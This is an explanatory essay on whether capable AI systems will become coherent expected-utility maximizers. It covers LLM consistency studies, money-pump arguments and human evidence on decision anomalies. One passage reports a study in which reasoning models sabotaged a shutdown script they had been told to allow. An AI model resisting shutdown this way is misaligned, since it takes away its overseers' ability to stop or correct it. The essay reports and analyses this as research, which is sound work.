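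*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models on the same questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each model was right more often on the questions where its runs were more alike, and for three of the four this link held after controlling for question difficulty. Consistency was a sign of competence in this study, which counts somewhat against the theory that the two don't go together.

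*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test. It applied other common measures of consistency to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues, and most of them improved as models grew. It also found cases where error-incoherence gave the opposite of the intuitive answer. The paper describes the earlier one as claiming that coherence gets worse with size, which is stronger than what the revised version says, but the reanalysis suggests that the upward trends in error-incoherence depend heavily on dividing by a shrinking total.

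Graham and colleagues also argued that variation between answers is often not incoherence. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the answers. In one test, researchers told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down, and the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. When later researchers made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the work, the sabotage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent resistance came from unclear instructions, which the models interpreted differently on different runs.

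So Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously good answer, and collected 20 answers to each from every model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions, separating two answers only if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. The score for a question is the entropy of the result,

H = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)

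where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each position. Twenty compatible answers score 0, and an even split between two positions scores 0.69. Raising e to the power of H turns the score into an effective number of positions, which for those two cases is 1 and 2.

Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't conclude that these models are coherent in general, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The test also contains no long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter.

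A different group of models did much worse. Misalignment researchers often create a misbehaving model on purpose by giving an ordinary one extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Graham and colleagues tested several such models, all made from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and found that the extra training had raised their scores by 0.10 to 0.85. When asked twenty times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time, while a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

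Most of these altered models did as well on a school mathematics test as before, although the two least coherent scored 16 and 20 points lower. Models of nearly the same ability can therefore differ greatly in coherence, which neither the hot mess theory nor its opposite predicts. The kind of training seems to matter a great deal. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless examples into the training data for two models with a political slant on economics, both became as consistent as ordinary models again, though the team ran only a few such trials.

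## Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

Training can make a model more or less consistent, so it matters whether inconsistency leads to losses that training would penalize. Yudkowsky's two-cent switch is the best-known attempt to show that the Allais pattern leads to such losses. The agent pays a penny to move the switch from A, a 10% chance of $1 million, to B, a 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die shows 9, it pays another penny to move the switch back. Whether an agent would lose those pennies depends on how it plans.

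### Three agents and one switch

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of planning. A naive agent picks the plan it likes best at the moment and doesn't ask whether it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best result it can expect to reach. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even if it would choose differently on coming to the later choice fresh. If all three have the Allais preferences and the switch starts at A, they end up as follows:

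| Agent | Dice show 00–89 (90%) | Dice show 90 (1%) | Dice show 91–99 (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | loses 1 cent | $1 million, less 2 cents | $1 million, less 2 cents |
| Sophisticated | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Resolute | loses 1 cent | loses 1 cent | $5 million, less 1 cent |

The naive agent does worse than the sophisticated one whatever the outcome, so it gets nothing for the pennies it pays. Allais preferences therefore cost money for an agent that can't predict its own choices, but the loss could come from either the preferences or the planning.

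The sophisticated agent refuses the first trade. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about the Allais paradox, which has an early version of the pump, gave this answer, saying they would leave the switch alone because they expected to pay to switch it back later. But an agent that refuses ends up with a 10% chance of $1 million, although it prefers a 9% chance of $5 million and could have had that for a penny. A defender of expected utility can fairly call this a failure by the agent's own standards, and a worse one than losing two cents.

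The resolute agent pays one penny. If the first die shows 9, it turns down a certain million because it planned to keep the gamble, so it gets the chances it preferred at the start. The switch therefore doesn't prove that an agent must obey independence to avoid a sure loss.

### Pumps that work on agents with foresight

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson doesn't count a missed gain as a sign of irrationality. Suppose someone keeps offering an agent one more dollar, without end, but an agent that accepts every offer must give everything back and pay a fee. A sensible agent has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar. If missing a sure gain were irrational, nobody could be rational in this situation. (As a forecast about AI, the point matters less, because a missed gain can lower a training score as much as a loss does.)

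In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore designs trades in which a sophisticated agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent knows every offer in advance and chooses by backward induction, working from the last offer back to the first.

One of these pumps works on the switch if it starts at B. The agent already has the 9% chance of $5 million that it prefers. But it knows that if the first die shows 9, someone will offer to move the switch to A for free, and that it will accept. So before the roll it pays a penny to have the switch locked at B, and it would pay much more if the lock were worth that much to it. An agent that left the switch alone would have the same gamble for free. The naive agent avoids this particular payment because it expects to stay at B and sees no need for a lock, but it then takes the free move to A.

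Gustafsson has another pump for Allais's original options, and it also works on people with the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent one of two Allais gambles. After the toss, someone offers a trade that costs $100:

| Coin | What the agent holds | What it can have for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | $1 million for sure |

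An agent with Allais preferences accepts either trade if it would pay $100 for the option it prefers. Before the toss, its chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, whether or not it trades, but trading costs it $100. A sophisticated agent foresees this and will pay, say, $50 before the toss to have the offers withdrawn. It could save the $50 by refusing both trades, but it knows that it won't.

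Foresight doesn't protect circular preferences either. In Yudkowsky's taxi example, the passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Suppose that a passenger in Berkeley will get three offers in turn, and that accepting one ends the series:

1. Pay $50 to stay in Berkeley.
2. Take a free ride to San Jose.
3. Take a free ride to San Francisco.

The passenger would accept the ride to San Francisco if it were offered, because they prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, the only alternative left. Knowing this, they would accept the earlier offer of San Jose, which they prefer to San Francisco. Knowing that, they pay $50 at once, because they prefer Berkeley to San Jose even at that price. They could have stayed in Berkeley for free by refusing all three offers.

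Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed this kind of pump to avoid a weakness in earlier ones, which relied on the assumption that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. In their pump, the agent accepts the first offer, so its reasoning doesn't need that assumption.

### Why keep to a plan?

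None of these pumps works on a resolute agent. Such an agent leaves the switch at B without a lock, keeps whichever gamble the coin gives it, and stays in Berkeley. So whether the risk of exploitation rules out the Allais preferences depends on whether resolute choice makes sense. Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

The main reason is decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open should guide a choice. When the first die shows 9, the resolute agent can choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and it prefers the certain million. But it made its plan when the die could still have shown something else, and keeping to that plan now means taking the gamble, which it likes less.

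A defender of resolute choice might say that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it now wants the gamble. But then the agent has to give up its original preferences to escape the pump, which supports the case against them. Adopting the plan might instead make the agent unable to touch the switch, but the original problem didn't include that option, and a trader could charge for it. The agent could also value keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about money already spent, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

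These are good objections to the idea that a rational agent may be resolute, but they are weaker as a forecast of what machines will do. An AI need not ignore its past when it chooses. A language model's next action depends on all the text in its context, including any plan it wrote earlier, and developers can score a whole task instead of each step. Training could therefore produce an agent that finishes what it planned, whether or not its reasons for doing so are rational. This protection against exploitation would fail if the agent lost its notes partway through.

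### The missing assumption

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, attacked an earlier step in the argument. Thornley found that none of the theorems writers on AI usually cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utility functions, but neither involves losses. The arguments about sets of bets that guarantee a loss restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Wald's theorem compares better and worse strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

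Completeness therefore needs its own defense, and the natural one is a money pump argument. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and still can't if the Oslo job pays ten euros more a month. They could swap the better-paid Oslo offer for the Lisbon one, then swap that for the lower-paid Oslo offer. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with ten euros a month less.

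Thornley proposes that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid Oslo job, this person would refuse the ordinary Oslo job and stay with Lisbon. They have no preference between those two jobs, so the rule doesn't make them act against their preferences. Thornley proved that it never does, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backward from them, and has transitive preferences wherever it has any. An agent with Allais preferences needs much more resolve to avoid exploitation, because it has to turn down a million that it wants.

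In the discussion under the essay, Gustafsson objected that the better-paid job is no longer available when the person chooses between Lisbon and the ordinary Oslo job, so they have no reason to let it affect their decision. Thornley answered that his essay was about how advanced AI will behave, not about what reason requires, and that an AI might follow the rule because it prevents losses. Thornley has the better case about how AI will behave, since an agent can follow a useful rule without a philosophical justification for it.

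The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions, so it was misleading to say that no such theorems exist. He had made much the same point about completeness in earlier writing. The two eventually agreed on a corrected version: an agent that has complete preferences and never chooses a strategy that is worse by its own standards must look like an expected utility maximizer. This result is substantial but doesn't cover agents whose preferences have gaps.

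Another commenter doubted that a powerful and useful system would have such gaps, and asked for a realistic example. One reply gave the example of a market, as described by the researcher John Wentworth. If traders make a deal only when it suits all of them, the market has no preference between two outcomes that they rank differently. The doubter liked the example, but still thought the arguments applied quite strongly. Others suggested an AI that falls back on a default action whenever a situation is unlike its training, and pointed out that working out a preference between every pair of options could take more effort than it is worth.

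Gaps in preferences can still leave an agent worse off. Suppose someone holds the ordinary Oslo job and can keep it or move on to a choice between Lisbon and the better-paid Oslo job. They may keep the ordinary job, since they don't rank it below Lisbon, and so miss the better-paid Oslo job, which they definitely prefer. A critic argued that such an agent would do better to settle its preferences beforehand, and that a trader could charge it for the chance to do so. Thornley also accepted that as the agent turns down more options, its choices come to resemble those of an agent with complete preferences, though the process might take a very long time or never finish.

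### Three premises about advanced AI

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales considers AI that is roughly as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. He divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them, but tries to preserve part of each.

The argument's first premise is that an agent that violates any of the axioms is vulnerable to trades that guarantee it a loss. Bales thinks such trades exist for violations of transitivity and independence, and suspects they exist for violations of completeness too, though Thornley disagrees. Nobody has found any for violations of continuity.

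Suppose an agent would accept no chance of a broken leg, however small, to raise a prize from $10 to $20. If it holds a gamble that almost certainly pays $20 but might break its leg, it will pay a penny to remove the risk, even when the risk is one in a trillion. That may be foolish, but the penny removes a real risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss. Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as almost a money-pump argument. Bales suggests either leaving out the continuity axiom, which gives a model that predicts less, or keeping it as a convenient simplification.

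The next premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers, market competition and AI itself will work to remove weaknesses that make a system less capable.

Bales doubts that all this effort will remove the weakness completely, partly because successful institutions tolerate circular preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, who vote on three plans:

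| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

A board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, if Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still let boards decide by majority vote, so either the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales adds that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do, perhaps because a mind that makes finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict.

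He also thinks that the benefits of coherence are smaller than they look. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have something the agent wants. Someone determined to take the agent's money can also use fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, and even perfect coherence doesn't protect against those.

Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into learning more about finance, and calculating expected utility exactly becomes impractical when an agent describes the world in fine detail. An AI with circular preferences might also not want a coherent successor. To build one, it would have to leave out at least one of its preferences, and the successor would then pay for things the AI considers worse.

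Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete protection plausibly outweigh the benefits, though he quantifies neither. His point about exploiters doesn't answer every version of the argument, because some versions don't involve an exploiter. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator wastes lives without anybody taking advantage of him, and Omohundro's badly divided memory slows a computer down every time it runs. Bales grants that events alone can lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, but thinks this justifies protection only against the series that are likely to occur. That seems right, but it still leaves plenty of incoherence to remove, because the situations an agent often meets account for most of what it does.

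The remaining premise is that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales thinks this knowledge alone doesn't help at all.

### The passenger who likes taxis

Shah objected in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. If an agent's complete history has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the agent has maximized its utility, whatever it did. This is true even of a creature that only twitches at random.

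The passenger in Yudkowsky's taxi loop has wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in and how much money they have. But if they enjoy taxi rides, they have bought three rides at $50 each and made no mistake. Bales makes the same point with a trader who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The trader may want a banana in the morning, a carrot at noon and an apple in the evening.

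The axioms restrict the pattern of preferences among outcomes, but someone has to decide first what counts as an outcome and whether two outcomes are the same. If disappointment counts as part of the outcome, for example, Allais's choices are consistent with the axioms.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, looked for a definition of coherence that would rule out the taxi loop without ruling out sensible behavior. If preferences are about whole histories, any series of actions is coherent. If they are about the state of the world at each moment, the loop seems incoherent, but so do some reasonable goals. An author may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment doesn't show whether that has happened. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely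 remembering having played the rest.

Even this definition doesn't firmly rule out the loop, because the passenger never returns to quite the same state. They are a little older and they remember the trip. An agent that is indifferent between all states can also do anything without being incoherent. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to ask instead how goal-directed a system is, accepting that this is partly a matter of judgment.

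A reply to Ngo proposed treating two histories as the same outcome unless some process that might shape the agent is likely to favor one over the other. No developer cares about the exact order of a robot's random twitches, so no utility function over these broader outcomes ranks one order above another. Gustafsson uses a similar rule, treating two outcomes as the same if a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. Both proposals make the theory informative again, but only by adding judgments about which differences matter.

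These judgments are easy for many practical systems but much harder for a system whose goals nobody chose. A company that sends an AI agent to arrange travel, for example, cares about arrival times and cost, so it will count the loop as waste even if the agent's behavior can be described as a preference for taxi rides. The agent's developers decide what the outcomes are when they decide what to score.

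More observations can also help tell these passengers apart. One who likes rides should prefer a long ride to a short one at the same price and turn down a free helicopter trip, while one with circular preferences about cities should be happy to travel by any means. These tests work only if the agent's tastes are fairly simple, since a sufficiently strange utility function could fit every result. Bales suggests simplicity as one possible restriction on the utility functions of advanced AI, but admits that such restrictions require knowledge about future systems that nobody has yet.

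### Which anomalies cost something

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, takes a position between Yudkowsky and his critics. She argues that incoherence creates pressure to change, because an agent that keeps losing things it cares about has a reason to change itself, and people trying to improve it have a reason to change it too. This pressure doesn't determine when or how far the agent will change, or what goals it will end up with. For example, a passenger can escape the taxi loop by dropping any one of three preferences, and the city where they settle depends on which one they drop.

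Bales holds a similar view. He expects advanced AI to be pushed toward behaving like an agent that nobody can exploit, particularly in situations it often faces and where exploitation is a serious risk.

On that basis, some anomalies should disappear much sooner than others. Framing effects cost money in simple trades. The students who picked the worse pair of bets needed to notice that their two choices added up to a bad deal, and being resolute or sophisticated would not have helped them. Overpricing a long shot is just as easy to exploit, because an agent that pays its own inflated price loses value in a single purchase.

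An agent with circular preferences loses out whenever it can trade its way around the loop, and foresight alone does not protect it. An agent with gaps in its preferences, meaning pairs of options that it neither ranks nor considers equally good, can avoid losses by following a rule that never requires it to act against the preferences it does have.

The Allais and Ellsberg choices do no harm in a single decision, but they do when an uncertain situation unfolds in stages and the agent can change its mind in between. Most long projects are like this, and the agent can lose without anyone exploiting it. Suppose an AI agent runs a small drug company, and a new drug has a 10% chance of passing its first trial. If it passes, the company can sell it for a certain $1 million or develop it further for a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the trial, an agent with Allais preferences favors the bigger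 prize and spends money preparing for further development. If the trial succeeds, the agent then prefers the certain $1 million, so it sells the drug and the preparation is wasted.

A naive agent would repeat this with every new drug. A sophisticated one would avoid the waste by planning to sell from the start, or by paying for a contract that forbids a sale. A resolute one would develop the drug as planned, and an expected utility maximizer would choose one policy and stay with it. Losses like these push an agent to stop abandoning its plans, which it can do without giving up the Allais preferences. A company could remove the waste by training its agent to finish what it starts, and the agent could still give Allais's answers to a one-off question.

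## Do people lose the anomalies with ability, reflection or experience?

Those who expect capable AI to lose the anomalies assume they are mistakes that better thinking or repeated losses would correct. Experimenters can test this assumption on people, who differ in ability, practice and how long they have thought about a problem. The results can't settle what machines will do, but if an anomaly survives in able, experienced people who understand the objection to it, carelessness is a poor explanation.

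### Ability

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' answers to classic problems with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In 1998 they reported that students with greater cognitive skills were less prone to several biases, including being swayed by whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Their 2008 paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, listed many biases that test scores did not predict.

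Part of the difference came from the study design. When each student answered both versions of a problem like the one about 600 lives, more able students gave matching answers more often. When each student saw only one version, the wording affected high scorers about as much as low scorers. Ability helped people avoid a contradiction they could see, but did little to make them imagine the other wording. The 2008 list also includes the preference for certainty in Allais-type gambles.

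Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, studied caution over tiny sums, which by Rabin's argument no plausible utility function can explain. They gave 92 final-year pupils at a school in Santiago, Chile, five choices between 250 pesos (about 40 cents) for sure and an even chance of a larger sum, from 400 to 1,000 pesos. Only 11% picked the option with the higher average payoff all five times. Pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on practice math exams were about six percentage points more likely to do so. A year later, with 81 pupils and slightly different sums, 33% did, and the difference linked to math scores was two to five points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

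Only five pupils in the second group made any mistake when the researchers asked them which of two such averages was larger, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The abler pupils may just have been more likely to do the sum unprompted. In a third experiment, 37 younger pupils made some of their choices while holding seven digits in memory, and this made them more cautious on one of two sets of gambles. All these samples are small. In a pilot study at Harvard, only 36% of the students with a perfect math SAT score were risk-neutral, so this anomaly is common even among people of very high ability.

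The measure counts risk-neutral choices, so a careless pupil scores badly whether or not they dislike risk. In the first Chilean list, the gamble had the higher average payoff in four of the five questions, so a pupil who answered at random would have looked too cautious. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 30 studies, found no credible link between ability and dislike of risk. It attributes the apparent links to tasks in which random answers look like an attitude to risk.

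The largest study of this kind, *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014), measured consistency directly. In each of 25 decisions, 1,182 Dutch adults divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that chance would pick one of the two to pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. If someone's choices contradict one another, no utility function over the amounts in the two accounts can fit them. The size of the contradiction determines a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully consistent. The average was about 0.88, which means roughly that people's choices fitted some utility function only if the researchers ignored 12% of each budget. People with more education and income scored higher. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth than people with similar incomes and education.

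That is a large difference, although it doesn't show that consistency makes people rich. This kind of consistency is also a weaker requirement than expected utility. Someone who follows Buchak's theory, and so may choose A and D in Allais's problem, could get a perfect score, because one stable ranking would fit all their choices. The evidence on ability therefore supports the claim that more able people make fewer errors in carrying out whatever preferences they have, but it is much less clear that they have different preferences about risk.

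### Arguing with people about the axioms

Savage changed his answers to Allais's problem after thinking about them. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. Their 29 subjects answered Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, with imaginary money. Subjects who violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and subjects who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. Then they chose again. Violating the principle was the most common response both times.

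Half a century later, economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the Allais part with 147 subjects and real payments. At first, 60 subjects violated the principle, about half of them in Allais's direction and half in the opposite one. After the arguments, 61 violated it, 50 of them in Allais's direction.

Savage's argument converted 32 of its 60 readers (53%), and Allais's led 31 of its 87 readers (36%) to adopt his pattern. The total stayed about the same because these shifts nearly canceled out, but its makeup changed. Most people who started with the opposite pattern, which nobody defends, gave it up. Allais gained 31 people and lost only 16 to the principle, but he had about twice as many people to win over as to lose, and his argument was no more persuasive per reader than Savage's.

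Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion much closer to Savage's. They showed 110 students, mostly at Ohio State University, a set of rules drawn with colored circles. For each rule, the students could let it choose for them or choose for themselves. About 85% accepted each sensible rule. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules the researchers had also written, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A".

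Then the students chose between gambles that tempt people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed each student every conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made, and let them drop the rule, change the choice or leave things alone:

| Rule | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
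|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when asked again | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Don't switch when an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Don't take a gamble that is worse at every level of prize | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |

(Rows add up to less than 100% when some people changed something but were still inconsistent.) Across all six sensible rules, students changed their gambles in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

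The conclusion holds well for transitivity but poorly for independence, the rule that matters most here. Students left nearly half of their conflicts with independence unresolved. In a shorter online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% too. These revisions are therefore weak evidence that people accept independence.

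The online participants also took a test of reflection, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their gambles to fit the independence rule and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the rule. So the more reflective participants were, if anything, less inclined to change their choices to fit the rule.

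Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data rule by rule. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about options that disappear. A new experiment with 451 people tested only the rule about disappearing options and confirmed the result, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other rules, especially those that mix gambles together, are harder to grasp, so people can't see what they did wrong even after someone points it out.

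Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the original design had favored the axioms. It presented them alongside absurd rules, which make any sensible rule look attractive, and gave people no reason to reject them. It also let people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, let everyone revise everything, and showed the gambles side by side so that people could see what they would miss in each case.

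The share of the 237 subjects in Bonn who then accepted each rule ranged from 83% for never taking a worse gamble to 40% for branch independence, the rule that Allais's subjects break and a version of the sure-thing principle for known probabilities. A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and corrected their choices, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions counted as intentional. That figure is probably higher than it would be for gambles in general, because the researchers picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. The intentional group could also include people who never understood a rule and changed nothing.

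These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck averaged results across simple rules that almost everyone wants to follow and complicated ones that people disagree about. The Osnabrück economists tested only the sure-thing principle and gave people arguments both for and against it. In every experiment on independence and related rules, some people change their choices to follow the rule, some refuse to, and many leave the contradiction unresolved.

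Refusal doesn't prove that a choice is reasonable, however. In the Ohio experiment, students kept nearly half of the gambles that were worse at every level of prize, although 90% of the students had accepted the rule against such gambles. Almost no one defends those choices. In an experiment published in 2025, participants learned to switch between two displays of the same gambles, one of which made the better option much easier to see, but they still chose the worse one almost as often as before. Allais's pattern is different because there is an argument for it, and hearing that argument persuades people.

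### Losing money, and watching others lose it

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk their subjects out of preference reversals by describing how a trader could exploit them. In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made such trades with people who showed reversals, taking real money from them. After about three losses, the reversals had nearly vanished.

Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that people who lost money when experimenters exploited their preference reversals on one set of gambles also made fewer reversals on another set, where nobody was exploiting them. They did this mostly by lowering their price for the long shot, while their preferences between bets stayed the same. This fits the explanation that people overprice long shots, and it means the losses corrected their faulty prices, not their preferences.

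Jacinto Braga and two colleagues (2009), in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones*, had people sell bets in repeated auctions. The usual reversals faded, but opposite ones appeared, in which people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. Sellers who had just watched a long shot lose seem to have lowered their price for it too far.

People also show the Allais pattern less after seeing how their gambles turn out. In *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) gave people common-ratio problems repeatedly. Choices moved toward expected utility when people saw the outcome of each gamble they chose, and moved less when people could only think again. Repetition can make choices more consistent even when people see no outcomes. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*,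 Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. More of them behaved as expected utility maximizers in the last round than in the first, and those who learned to do so had higher cognitive ability than those who didn't.

We would expect people to drift toward expected utility in repeated play whether or not their first answers were errors, because someone who plays a gamble many times has a good reason to care about its average payoff. Buchak gives this reason for why a cautious person should accept a thousand favorable bets while refusing one. Only a test in which people learned from repeated play and then faced a single large gamble would distinguish the two possibilities.

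The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from trading cards. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List gave 148 people at a sports-memorabilia show one of two souvenirs, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would have swapped. Only 23% of ordinary visitors did, because people tend to value a thing more once they own it. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, and frequent traders among the visitors behaved like dealers. List later found that dealers were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't deal in.

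People who like trading may already be less attached to their belongings, so the comparison alone can't show that experience caused the difference. Still, the anomaly is almost absent among these traders, who practise regularly, see results quickly and have their own money at stake.

Professional traders in Chicago did worse on a different problem. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Michael Haigh and John List (2005) compared 54 of them with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, players received a new stake and could bet any part of it. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it, for an average gain of about 17 cents per dollar bet. Some players saw the result after every round, and others only after every third round.

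How often people see their results shouldn't matter much, because the gamble is the same. But a single round ends in a loss 67% of the time, while three equal bets added together end in a loss only 30% of the time, so someone who hates losses and sees every result will bet less. Students bet about 51% of their stake when they saw every result and 62% when they saw results in threes. The traders bet roughly 45% and 75%. Despite their years of experience, the traders were more sensitive than the students to how the results were grouped. They see gains and losses all day at work, which may have trained them to react to each one.

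### How solid is the Allais pattern?

Whether people show the Allais paradox in the first place depends partly on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments on Allais's original type of problem, from 29 studies with nearly 9,000 observations, and called the pattern a "fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenters list plain probabilities instead of describing the gamble in stages. When the risky options split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes, people tend to violate the independence axiom in the opposite direction.

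That list explains some results from the early experiments. Kahneman and Tversky's 61% came from a problem whose middle prize was nearly as large as its top one. Another of their experiments split the gamble into two stages, and players ignored the chance of winning nothing that both options shared.

The common-ratio version has been studied more and is more disputed. A survey of 143 experiments found the effect in 78% of them, but Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and three colleagues argued in 2024 that noise alone can produce it. Suppose someone obeys expected utility but makes a random error in each comparison, with a standard deviation of 1.4 units of utility. If the sure prize beats the gamble by one unit, this person takes the sure prize 76% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four shrinks the gap to a quarter of a unit while the errors stay the same size, so the person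 now takes the smaller prize only 57% of the time. An experimenter would report this fall as a violation of independence, although the person's underlying preferences satisfy it.

McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that comparing average valuations is also biased under a common model of noise, unless people are exactly risk-neutral. They recommend a stricter test on choices, under which people show the anomaly only if the majority prefers the sure prize in one problem and the riskier option in the other. The noisy person in the example doesn't show the anomaly on this test, because they still choose the smaller prize 57% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects do, since 78% took $30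 for sure and only 42% took the 25% chance of it.

By that standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. The same test on McGranaghan and colleagues' data finds each effect in 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the gap to the choice of prizes and probabilities. Experimenters have mostly tested a narrow range where the common-ratio effect is strong, while the 2024 experiments covered a wider one. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested both kinds of Allais problem on new data in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. Their method doesn't depend on how the noise works, and they found systematic preferences that noise can't explain.

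The pattern is real, then, but it appears only with some numbers. This doesn't count against Allais's defenders, because Buchak's theory also produces his choices only for some values of the prizes, and prospect theory has similar limits. A person or machine that obeys the axiom on one pair of gambles may break it on the next, so a test on one pair can't show that they obey it in general.

### Anomalies without any risk

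Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, raised a more basic doubt about what these experiments measure. Participants valued gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what Oprea calls mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is a riskless $2.50 described in a roundabout way. They priced the mirrors much as they priced the gambles, with the distortions that prospect theory attributes to attitudes toward probability and loss. Those who distorted the mirrors most also tended to distort the gambles most.

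If that is right, many people who seem to overweight small chances are struggling to combine two numbers and end up with an answer somewhere in the middle. A machine that multiplies without effort would not have this trouble.

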